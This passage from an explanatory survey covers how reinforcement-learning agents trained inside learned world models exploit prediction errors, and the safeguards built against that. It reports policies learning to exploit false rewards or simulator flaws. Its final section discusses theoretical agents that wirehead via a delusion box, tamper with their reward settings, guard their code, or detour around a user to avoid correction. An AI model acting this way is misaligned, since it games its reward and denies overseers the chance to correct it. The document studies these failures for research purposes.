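- R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58

| Imagined step | Critic's value before the step | λ-return if the head predicts 0 | λ-return if it predicts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 4 to tile 5 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Tile 5 to side room | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Side room to shelf | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

With a correct reward head, all three advantages are negative and the actor learns to avoid the detour. The single wrong prediction makes all three positive, so the actor becomes more likely to take each step of the detour.

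The critic then learns the inflated returns too. Once it has raised its value for the side room, an imagined rollout that stops at the door also gets a high estimated return, even though it never reaches the shelf and contains no wrongly predicted reward. After enough updates, the error can spread along the whole corridor.

A false reward that the agent can collect repeatedly does more damage. If the head predicts 0.6 for every step the robot is parked at the shelf, staying there forever appears to be worth 6, while a delivery is never worth more than 1. At DreamerV3's discount factor, even a false reward of 0.01 per step would add up to more than 3.

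A version of this problem arose during the development of DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues noticed that the randomly initialized reward head and critic sometimes predicted large rewards, which delayed the start of learning. They now initialize the output weights of both to zero, so that both predict zero at first.

### Correction by real experience

The first three Dreamers keep acting in the real environment while they learn. If the actor learns to favor the shelf, the robot drives there, the scale sends nothing, and the agent stores a reward of 0. The reward head trains on this record and predicts less reward at the shelf, so imagined trips there stop producing reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a closed loop between real experience and imagination. The loop also works outside simulators. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites DayDreamer, which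 updates the world model, actor and critic of physical robots as they gather experience with their latest policy.

The correction reaches the actor indirectly, because the actor trains only on imagined rollouts. DreamerV3's critic depends more directly on real experience because it also trains on recorded rewards, with 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. The targets for this additional training still combine the recorded rewards with returns from imagined rollouts.

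The actor also can't raise its score by changing the world model's predictions. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) explains that DreamerV2 keeps the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn. The actor can still find states where the reward head is wrong, but its updates can't make the reward head less accurate.

As in Sutton's maze, the loop mostly corrects errors that make something look too good. Like MBPO, it also depends on real mistakes being harmless. That is a fair assumption in a video game such as Minecraft, where DreamerV3 could practise for 100 million steps and every trained agent found diamonds, but perhaps not for a robot near people.

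### Dreamer 4: recordings only

Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, is the agent that learned to obtain Minecraft diamonds without playing the game during training. It had 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It replaces the recurrent model with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and trains in three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video from past frames and actions.
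2. A policy head learns to imitate the players, and a reward head learns to predict when a player completes one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore or crafting a pickaxe.
3. The policy head improves by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, which start from recorded situations. The predicted rewards now determine what counts as an improvement.

If the reward head overrates something in the third phase, no real game will reveal the error. Hafner and colleagues instead rely on several design choices that limit how far errors can spread.

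Phase three trains only the policy head and a new value head. The transformer is frozen, and the predictions of video and reward stay the same. Hafner and colleagues report that training the whole transformer helps slightly but requires keeping the earlier training losses on so that the other parts continue to work.

**A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour.** Dreamer 4 keeps a frozen copy of the policy from phase two, which imitates human players. The training objective adds 0.3 times the KL divergence of the current policy from this copy. If the copy would take an action half the time, always taking it gives a divergence of 0.7. If the copy would take it once in 10,000 times, always taking it gives 9.2. The policy can therefore choose among actions that players commonly take with little penalty, but the penalty is large for actions they almost never take.

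**Dynamics learned from ordinary play.** Successes are rare in the recordings, so half of the training clips in the later phases show a player completing a task. The part of the model that predicts what happens next trains only on the other half, a uniform sample. Hafner and colleagues did this "to avoid optimistic generations". If one in ten attempts to find iron succeeds in ordinary play, 55% of attempts in the two halves combined would succeed, and a model trained on both might learn that digging usually produces iron.

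The policy and reward heads take the world model's state as input, but the world model isn't given the agent's task. If it were, it might learn that players who look for diamonds tend to find them, and then predict that the agent will find diamonds just because that is its task.

Even with these choices, the reward head still trains on the enriched mixture of clips, so it might overestimate the reward when an image leaves it unclear whether a task succeeded. The policy update also uses only the sign of each advantage, so in the side-room example, the advantage of 0.05 on the first step would count as much as the 0.50 on the last.

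MOPO and MOReL estimate where the model is unreliable, whereas the KL penalty relies on the assumption that the model is reliable wherever people usually go. The penalty would not have helped with the fire door either, since people would have used the door while it was open.

### What the Minecraft results show

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 real games of up to 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. Comparing the same agent before and after phase three is the best way to judge the effect of imagined practice.

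| Item obtained | Before imagined practice | After imagined practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The diamond result is based on only seven games, but the gain on the iron pickaxe is far too large to be due to chance. Successful agents also crafted the pickaxe sooner, after 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0. Practice on predicted rewards therefore improved real performance, which could not have happened if the policy had mainly learned to exploit the model.

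Exploitation may still have occurred. Phase three may have raised the imagined return much more than the real one, and real success rates alone can't show such a gap. None of the agents compared lacked only the KL penalty or only the uniform sampling, so we also can't tell which safeguard mattered, or whether any did.

In a separate test, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside world models, such as digging a pit, building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best earlier model. This is good evidence that Dreamer 4's model responds correctly to sensible actions, but the player was not looking for errors to exploit, whereas reinforcement learning in effect does. The model also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the simulated inventory sometimes change over time. These inventory errors are worrying when the rewards depend on obtaining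 items.

The results provide even less information about the agent's goals. During the tests, a fixed list of prompts specified what the agent should pursue: ten logs, then planks, then a crafting table, and so on until the diamond. Nobody needed to find out what it would pursue if the prompts conflicted with its habits.

### Fresh data and the KL penalty do different jobs

Some of the missing comparisons come from a different agent. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to control a team of five heroes in a battle game. The policy practised only in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, far longer than Dreamer's, while the world model kept training on the policy's latest real games.

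Even with fresh data, the policy in two runs repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Its imagined reward barely reflected the collapse. The policy had learned to stop fighting in the real games because the world model overestimated the reward for gathering experience safely and the reward included a penalty for dying. Removing that penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Adding a KL penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point prevented the collapse, though Kieto tried each of these changes in only one run.

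Kieto then tested whether the fresh data helped by training the same policy in two frozen world models. The policy started with a 53% win rate. This fell to 49% after training in the older model, from before the fresh data, and rose to 58% after training in the newer model, which had learned from the policy's own games. The older model predicted 1.8 times as many falling towers as occurred in those games, and the newer one predicted 1.2 times as many.

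In this game, the KL penalty seems to have prevented a collapse, and real data made further improvement possible. All the wins came against one opponent, from the side of the map that the game favours. Still, the result makes it plausible that Dreamer 4's KL penalty has a real effect, and that an agent with no fresh data will eventually stop improving.

### Rollouts that return to the familiar

A defence that relies on ensemble disagreement works only if the ensemble's predictors disagree when a rollout has gone wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether they do in Dreamer's recurrent state-space model and found that they often don't.

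They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged "cheetah", hopping on one leg and running with a two-legged walker. For each task they trained five agents from different random seeds, for a million steps each. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the model's next state, and measured how much the five predictions differed. They then ran the trained policies in imagined rollouts of 50 steps, starting some where the predictions differed least and others where they differed most.

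They ran the same actions in the simulator to find out what would really have happened. To compare the result with the model's predictions, they added a decoder that translated the model's internal states into body positions. The decoder hardly affected the agents' performance.

From familiar starting states, the error in body position grew throughout the rollout while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, even as the error kept growing. When the model received observations during the rollout, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones, so the decoder's translation can't explain the growing error.

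Berger and colleagues propose that familiar states act as an *attractor* for the model's predictions. Suppose the robot's wheels are slipping on the carpet at tile 4, which rarely happens in its data. After a few imagined steps, the model predicts that the robot is rolling smoothly past tile 8, as it does on most trips. The five networks' predictions of what follows from tile 8 agree, and may all be correct for a robot that is there, but the real robot is still stuck on the carpet.

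The evidence for the attractor is a set of plots. Berger and colleagues took the best agent for each task, compressed its internal states to two dimensions, and drew arrows showing how the states change. Rollouts from unfamiliar states bent towards the main streams of arrows. In a similar running task, a model that works directly with body positions became unstable instead, and its disagreement rose along with its error. The authors call this analysis qualitative and its results observations, not definitive findings. The measurements of error and disagreement do not depend on these plots.

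The model also systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received observations, so the reward head was probably working properly but was given the wrong states. A competent agent does well most of the time, so its familiar states are mostly good ones. If an imagined stumble turns back into a smooth run, the model predicts the reward for running.

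This could weaken both kinds of pessimism. A penalty like MOPO's would reduce the reward for the first few unfamiliar steps and then barely change it. MOReL's rule would do better from unfamiliar starts because it would end those rollouts at once. From familiar starts, neither method would adjust for the growing error. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix this and that the model itself has to change.

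However, they did not show that the inflated rewards made the policies worse. That would happen only if the model underestimated the consequences of some mistakes more than others, so that a risky action appeared to turn out as well as a safe one. Their 50-step rollouts were also about three times as long as those Dreamer trains on.

### A small gap on one task

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, May 2026) reports the opposite result for one task. The method adds planning to Dreamer. At each step, the policy proposes a sequence of actions, the planner makes five variants and adjusts each one to raise its predicted return, and the agent carries out the first action of the best variant. It then observes the result and plans again. The agent has many opportunities to exploit the model because it searches for high predicted returns before every action.

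Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a motor at the joint between two hanging rods has to swing them upright. The differences were small over three seeds, with ten test episodes per seed. They conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the planning horizon is short (15 steps) and replanning at every step compensates for errors. They add that their models may be less accurate in other environments.

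These two explanations largely reconcile the studies. A planner that starts each forecast from a new observation resembles the rollouts with observations in *Biased Dreams*, which were also accurate. The imagined rollouts that caused problems in that paper ran for 50 steps without observations.

Another possible reason for the small gap is that the agent with the planner scored only 147 out of a possible 1,000 on Acrobot Swingup. If most of its familiar states earn little reward, being pulled back to them would not produce a high forecast, even if the attractor were present. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could measure both the pull and the reward error on the same agent as it improves from poor to good on a task.

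Planning and imagined training also use forecasts differently. *Physical AI* points out that a planner uses them to choose the next action, while imagined training passes their errors into the policy and value function. A planner can replace a bad plan for one step when the next observation arrives, but an update to the network stays until other training removes it. This difference can't be the whole explanation here, because Spieler and Behnke's agent also trained its policy in imagination.

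Their study gives some support for treating disagreement as a warning sign. On a difficult task with a simulated dog, using a different world model, episodes had much lower returns when five value functions disagreed more. The rank correlation between disagreement and return was −0.80 with their planner and −0.93 with the policy alone. But they measured this along real episodes, where observations keep the state correct. *Biased Dreams* shows how the signal can disappear when the states are imagined.

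### A wrong forecast or a new goal?

A mistaken prediction is enough to explain nearly all of these cases. Berger and colleagues held the policies fixed and measured errors in predicted states and rewards, so their results can't show that any policy began pursuing a new goal. The return gap on Acrobot Swingup can't show this either.

Kieto's battle game is the closest to an exception, because the policy's behaviour changed direction, from fighting and winning to avoiding fights. Most likely, training was still selecting the policy for the same reward, but the world model was wrong about which behaviour would earn it. Someone who watched only the games could reasonably call the change goal drift, but a win was still worth 100 points in the training reward, so the policy's real return almost certainly fell along with its wins. It would not have fallen if the policy had found a loophole in the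 reward.

Dreamer normally acts with the actor alone, without looking ahead, so it doesn't use the reward head once training is over. If an engineer corrected the head's prediction for the shelf after training, the robot would still drive into the side room. With a planner like Spieler and Behnke's, the same correction could change the next action, at least once the value function had been corrected too. A forecasting error during Dreamer's training can therefore become a lasting tendency in the policy. If the robot skilfully sought out the shelf wherever someone moved it, we could predict its behaviour better by saying that it wants to reach the shelf than by saying that it is wrong about the tray.

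Researchers could test this by giving a Dreamer agent a reward head with a known error, correcting the head after the agent has learned the wrong behaviour, and continuing training. If the behaviour soon disappeared completely, it would make sense to call it a mistaken forecast. Brown and Young's maze agents give some reason to expect otherwise, since features of an old goal kept part of their value after the agents had learned a new one.

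## Robot policies trained inside video world models

Robot engineers have adopted much the same method as Dreamer 4, in which a policy first imitates people and then practises in a learned model. The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and outputs robot arm movements. A policy trained only by imitation is limited to what its demonstrations cover. Reinforcement learning could take it further, but the most stable algorithms need a huge number of fresh attempts, and on a physical arm someone has to reset the objects after each one. Hand-built simulators avoid that work but rarely match the real robot closely. Engineers have therefore turned to video generators, which they retrain to predict what a robot's camera will show after a given movement.

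### How a drawn grasp becomes a reward

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, use a video generator with about five billion parameters. Practice works like this:

1. The policy looks at the latest frame and the instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions.
2. The generator draws the next few frames from these actions, the most recent frames and the first frame of the rollout.
3. A small classifier estimates from each new frame the probability that the task is complete. At 50% or more, the reward is 1 and the rest of the rollout no longer counts.
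4. Otherwise the policy looks at what the generator has drawn and acts again.
5. After a group of rollouts from the same starting point, training makes actions more likely if they came from rollouts that beat the group's average, and less likely if they came from the others.

The rule in step 5 is *group relative policy optimisation*. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rule uses no value function, so a false reward can't spread through one the way it did from the shelf in the side room. Without a value function, though, each rollout has to run until the task is finished, which can take hundreds of frames.

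If the gripper closes a centimetre to the side of the banana, the generator still produces video of the banana rising and landing on the plate, because in most of the training footage a gripper that closed near a banana lifted it. The classifier then reports a success, which is correct for the generated image.

Suppose this happens in one of eight rollouts, all of which would have failed in reality. The false success gets an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven get −0.35 each. With a correct world model, all eight would have scored 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. So when the policy can hardly do a task yet, much of its training signal may come from false successes.

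Jiang and colleagues call this *hallucination*, a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes when policy and generator interact. When training then favours the missed grasp, this is model exploitation, because the designers still want the banana on the plate and the classifier still rewards images that show it there. The classifier can also make mistakes, and long rollouts give it more opportunities to do so. If it misclassified one failed frame in 1,000 as a success, and these errors were independent, about 40% of failed 512-frame rollouts would earn the reward.

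As in other world models, the generator's errors grow as a rollout gets longer and as the policy moves away from the attempts the generator learned from.

### What WoVR's safeguards contribute

Besides a more stable video generator, WoVR (February 2026) has a safeguard against each kind of growth. Some rollouts start from frames recorded shortly before the policy tends to fail, so the generator doesn't have to draw the earlier frames. Partway through training, Jiang and colleagues also run the improved policy in the target environment and retrain the generator on the new recordings.

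The WoVR experiments used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. The simulator served as the real environment, which the video generator had to imitate. WoVR raised the average success rate of a policy trained on one demonstration per task from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator, with the same limit of 2,500 attempts for each set of ten tasks, reached only 44.6%.

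WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a video generator without these safeguards, reached 50.9% in Jiang and colleagues' runs. On the long tasks it stayed at 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to WMPO's less reliable world model, but the weak starting policy may matter too, since at a success rate of 13.8%, at least 30% of groups of eight attempts would contain no genuine success. When both methods started from a policy trained on all the demonstrations, which already completed 85.6% of the long tasks, WMPO gained 1.4 points and WoVR 5.8.

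To separate the safeguards, Jiang and colleagues removed them one at a time on two of the four sets of tasks.

| Training data for the world model | Starts near critical moments | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No practice in a world model | – | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | No | 79.7% |
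| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

A thousand extra attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, whereas a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. Data from the policy's own games also made the world model more useful in Kieto's battle game. Starting near critical moments added 2.8 points. However, most of the improvement came before the refresh, and is probably due in large part to the generator itself. Jiang and colleagues tested the generator's design choices, such as constant access to the first frame, only for their effect on video quality. They also excluded the long tasks from this comparison, although shorter rollouts should help most there.

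The training curves show the exploitation more directly. Before the refresh, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged. After the refresh, the two curves moved closer together.

The gains carried over to physical robots in tests with 30 trials per task. On a precise arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64% for WMPO. On a cheaper arm with noisier control, it rose from 16% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO. The original policy often dropped a slice of bread too early or never let go of it over the toaster. Practice in the video model largely removed both mistakes, which looks like a gain in skill at the intended task.

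### Practising one stage at a time

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. In the longest task, two arms pull the base of a box into position, put a phone in it, turn the lid over and pass it from one gripper to the other, and close the box. This takes about 700 control steps, or 70 seconds.

When the world model generated the whole task from the first frame, objects drifted or disappeared, and it overestimated how often the later stages succeeded, by more at each stage. Its estimates stayed much closer to the real completion rates when it started from recorded frames at the beginning of a stage. Zhou and colleagues therefore start imagined rollouts equally often from the beginning of each of the four stages, and train a separate classifier to reward each stage. They compared this method with several alternatives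 in 20 real trials each.

| Practice in the world model | Phones packed |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 50% |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 55% |
| Starts near one critical moment, as in WoVR | 50% |
| Starts at each stage, as often as the policy reaches it | 20% |
| Starts at each stage, equally often | 75% |

The version that scored 20% had the same world model, rewards and short rollouts as the one that scored 75%, and differed only in how often it practised each stage. It closed the lid in 4 of the 18 trials that got that far, compared with 6 of 7 for the original policy and 15 of 16 for the best version. Shorter rollouts were therefore not enough, and a policy can get worse at a skill that it practises too little in imagination.

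Zhou and colleagues also changed how the policy explores. Reinforcement learning adds random noise to actions to try out alternatives. Independent noise at every step makes the arm jitter, a kind of movement that is rare in the generator's training data. WoVR+ instead shifts all the actions in a short sequence in the same direction. On a simulated task with a bottle, the success rate after 50 updates was 92% with shared noise and 74% with independent noise.

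On that task and one other, unlimited practice in the simulator itself produced success rates of 95% and 99%. Practice in the WoVR+ world model produced 92% and 94%, so the model's errors lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points on these two tasks.

Zhou and colleagues ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in the world model and 120 times on the real robot, and the success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the model can be used to compare policies that weren't trained in it. But they made the comparison before any reinforcement learning in the model, and a high correlation is possible even if the world model overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points.

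### Scoring the hallucinations

WoVR needs new recordings to refresh its world model. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) instead keeps the world model fixed and trains a second network to estimate how far each imagined clip can be trusted.

To make training examples, Chen and colleagues feed recorded actions to the world model and compare the eight frames it generates with the frames the camera recorded. Three measures compare the content of the images, the depth of the scene and the motion in it. A fourth rates image quality without using the recording. They scale each measure to lie between 0 and 1, and define the hallucination score as 1 minus the average of the four. The network learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions, the current frame and the first frame. It can therefore score imagined clips that have no matching recording.

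During practice, the score H reduces the reward R:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, a success in a clip with H = 0.8 is worth 0.76. With α = 1, it is worth 0.2.

Chen and colleagues tested the network on 50 clips from LIBERO, 18 of which human annotators had labelled as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one accurate clip chosen at random, the network scores the hallucinated one higher 94% of the time (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). Image quality alone identifies the hallucinated clip in only 31% of such pairs, which is worse than chance, so the hallucinated clips in this sample tended to look better. It is odd, then, that image quality makes up a quarter of the score that the network learns to predict.

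The clips in this test came from recorded actions, not from a policy trained against the score. A policy trained that way can raise its score by completing the task or by finding false successes that the network misses, so a detector that works well on clips of recorded actions might work less well on that policy's clips.

The formula has another weakness, because the training rule divides by the group's standard deviation. If a hallucinated success is the only success in its group, multiplying its reward by 0.76 also multiplies the average and the standard deviation by 0.76, so its advantage is still 2.5. The penalty can lower a false success's advantage only if the group contains other successes. In a group of eight with one fairly reliable success (H = 0.1) and one false success (H = 0.8), their advantages at α = 0.3 are 1.9 and 1.3, so training still strongly reinforces the false one.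 At α = 1 they are 2.4 and 0.2.

On three sets of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%. Most of the gain came from practice in the world model, since the same system without the hallucination score reached 60.9%. (That system was WoVR without its refresh, so the result doesn't show that HaWMPO is better than the full WoVR.) The score added 8 points on tasks about spatial arrangement and 2.6 on tasks with different objects. On tasks with different goals, it lowered success by 2.4 points at α = 0.3 but raised it by 2.2 points in a run with α = 1. Chen and colleagues think that hallucinations are worse on these tasks, which therefore need a stronger penalty.

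Chen and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real robot. HaWMPO put a tissue in a box in 17 of 20 trials and headphones on a stand in 15 of 20, while WoVR succeeded in 16 and 13. With so few trials, differences of one and two successes could easily be due to chance, and they call the evidence preliminary.

### A world model too inaccurate to train in

Engineers could also test a world model before they let a policy practise in it. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dream to Remember* with A2World, a model pretrained on 2.1 million real robot trajectories and then adapted to four sets of LIBERO tasks. They wanted to use it for eight tasks from another set that it had not been trained on.

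Actions from demonstrations of the new tasks were replayed in A2World, which generated its own version of the camera footage. Policies trained to imitate the original demonstrations succeeded 74.9% of the time, while those trained on the generated replays succeeded 19.6% of the time. On the four familiar sets, the two kinds of policy were within a few points of each other.

Tharwat and colleagues concluded that a policy optimised inside A2World would exploit the world model's errors instead of learning the new tasks. This prediction is sensible, but they didn't run the optimisation to confirm it. Their test also replayed only competent human actions, which makes it easier to pass than reinforcement learning would be.

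A2World, though inaccurate, also helped a policy retain tasks it had already learned. While the policy learned each new task in the LIBERO simulator, A2World generated rollouts of the older ones, and a KL penalty kept the policy's behaviour in those rollouts close to what it had been before. The policy itself was frozen, and training changed only a small network that steers it. Over the eight tasks, success on a task fell by an average of 8 points after the policy had learned it, compared with 78 points without this rehearsal. The generated outcomes earned no reward, so the policy could not gain from a success that A2World showed wrongly. The rollouts only had to resemble the old tasks closely enough for the penalty to preserve the policy's earlier behaviour on them.

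Tharwat and colleagues trained policies entirely inside a world model when they had a better one. For a physical arm, they used a model trained on six hours of that robot's own play, and performance on three tasks improved by 20 to 40 points each. They penalized the policy for straying from the original policy's actions because they expected it to exploit this model too.

### A driving policy on public roads

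At least one policy trained in a learned simulator is already in everyday use. In March 2026, comma.ai, which sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, released *openpilot 0.11*. As far as the company knows, this was the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation to ship to users. The world model that provided the simulation has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video.

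*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method with no reward and no success classifier. The world model is given a few frames from later in the recorded drive, which indicate where the human driver ended up. The simulation pushes the car off course, the world model outputs a way to get back, and the policy learns to imitate it. The policy will copy a bad correction, but it gets no reward for steering towards situations that the world model portrays too favourably.

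The company's earlier simulator estimated the distance to everything in a real video frame and redrew the scene from a slightly different position, which left visible flaws in the image. A blog post by the developers, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, explains that some flaws depended on how far the simulator had moved the car, and that policies used them to predict the right action. For example, if the simulator shifted the car half a metre to the left, smears in the picture could reveal that it should steer right. A policy that relied on the smears would do well in the simulator but lose its main cue on a real road.

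The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* argue that a learned simulator solves this, because a policy that is smaller than its simulator "won't cheat". They report no test of this claim, and it is false in general, since the Doom controller was thousands of times smaller than its world model and still learned to cheat. Unlike the driving policy, that controller was trained to maximize reward and could read the predictor's memory. So openpilot may well be safe from that kind of cheating, but probably not because its policy is small.

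The evidence from the road is encouraging but indirect. The new policy settles at a sensible highway speed more reliably than its predecessors, and people who tried an early version came to prefer its speed control to conventional cruise control. Neither observation measures how often the policy makes mistakes on the road that it would not have made in the simulator.

Other carmakers are trying reinforcement learning. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving policy that was trained in a world model and then, in simulated tests, had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than a leading alternative. If the world model used for training also generates the test, a policy that exploits the model's errors will score as well as one that has learned to drive.

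## Would a planning agent keep its reward function?

The agents described so far could not change their reward functions. The delivery robot could jolt the scale in the tray, but it couldn't rewrite the program that turns the scale's signal into reward, or foresee that an engineer might rewrite it. A more capable planner could do both. It might then alter its reward function, stop engineers from altering it, or ignore such changes. Which it does depends mostly on how it scores the futures it imagines.

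### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program this *delusion box* to replace any observation with another. They asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use it.

An agent that maximises a reward signal would use a box that can deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r per step (between 0 and 1) if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since a world without the box can't give more than 1 per step. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and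 the agent can explore until it is that confident.

An agent with a goal defined by its observations would program the box to show that the goal had been met, and one that tries to predict its observations would program it to produce a predictable sequence. Only the agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it can't learn about the world from outputs it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't fully prove them.

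In the next setup, the environment can modify the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best possible reward-maximising agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to preserve its code. Once the box gives the maximum reward at every step, only a change to the code can lower the reward.

### Utility over the modelled world

As a remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. The delivery robot's utility would then depend on whether the parcel is in the tray according to the model, not on the signal from the scale.

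One of Hibbard's examples has a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves at random to one of two positions. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. It could make the box show a string of correct guesses, but its model includes the box, so those images would not raise its estimate of how often it is right.

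This gives the agent a reason to keep its view of the world clear, but only while there is something left to observe. Hibbard notes that in a world without randomness, an agent with an accurate model no longer gains from looking. The designer also has to describe the desired outcome before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match the wrong thing in the model or nothing at all. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses "wireheading" for an agent's direct manipulation of its own reward, after experiments in which rats stimulated their brains' pleasure centres. It also objects that some utility functions defined over states directly endorse self-delusion, for example if the designer carelessly values the state in which the robot sees a delivered parcel.

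The proposal also does nothing to prevent model exploitation. A robot that wrongly predicts that a fire door is open will push against the closed door just as persistently when its utility depends on the modelled parcel. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

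Hibbard also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not modify its own utility function. The agent judges any proposed change by its current function. By that standard, a successor with a different function can't do better than one with the same function, so an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement will keep its function. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalises such choices by letting each action also select the agent's next policy or utility function.

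Hibbard presents this result as reassuring, because an agent that doesn't delude itself won't turn itself into one that does. But the proof doesn't require the utility function to be right, so an agent with a wrong one has the same reason to keep it.

### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) worked out when *reward tampering* becomes a problem. Reward tampering means improperly influencing the process that produces the reward, either by changing the reward function or by corrupting its input. They look for *instrumental goals*. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward.

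In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object is worth +1 or −1. The agent flips a setting by standing on its tile. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings.

Write θₜ for the settings at step t and sₜ for the state. A *standard agent* maximises the rewards it expects to receive, each calculated with the settings in force at the time:

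R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …

A *current-reward agent* scores every future state with the settings it has now:

R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₁) + R(s₃; θ₁) + …

Jürgen Schmidhuber, later a co-author of *World Models*, proposed the second rule in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves. The rule does not specify what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. The agent may predict that it will act on its new settings after changing them, or it may plan as if it would keep acting on its present ones.

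A simplified version with two rocks and one diamond shows the difference. The agent chooses among three routes: the direct one passes the user, the second goes around the user, and the third crosses the diamond tile. The second and third each carry a penalty of 0.1 for the extra time. Afterwards the agent collects whatever its settings then reward: the diamond if it has passed the user, both rocks if it has gone around, and all three objects if it has crossed the diamond tile, which flips the diamond setting to +1.

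| How the agent scores each route | Past the user | Around the user | Across the diamond tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future settings (standard agent) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Current settings, expecting its behaviour to change | −1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Current settings, ignoring later changes | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The standard agent flips the setting and collects everything. Scoring with the current settings removes the incentive to flip it, since the diamond still counts as −1 even if a later function would reward it highly. But an agent that expects a correction to change its behaviour has a reason to avoid the user. If the user corrects it, it will fetch a diamond, which its current settings rate at −1, so it takes the detour and gathers rocks.

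The agent that ignores later changes sees the routes as differing only in how long they take, so it goes past the user and ends up fetching the diamond. It had planned for two rocks, and it does what the user wants because it was wrong about its own future.

That agent lets its designers correct it, but it doesn't seek correction. If the user stood slightly off the direct route, the agent would walk past and gather rocks. If the direct route crossed the diamond tile, it would flip the setting unintentionally. It would make no effort to protect a correct reward function from such accidents. It also can't prepare for a change in its goals, so on its way to the rocks it might destroy a diamond that it would want a minute later.

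Everitt and colleagues discuss another design, in which the agent does seek correction. The agent treats the user's true wishes as unknown and everything the user says or does as evidence about them. In a simplified example, the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Collecting both rocks without asking is worth 2 if the user wants rocks and −2 if the user wants diamonds, for an average of 0. Asking first is worth 2 or 1, for an average of 1.5, so even a long detour to the user is worthwhile.

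The weak point is that a designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct instruction as uninformative. Seeking information can also be dangerous in itself, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

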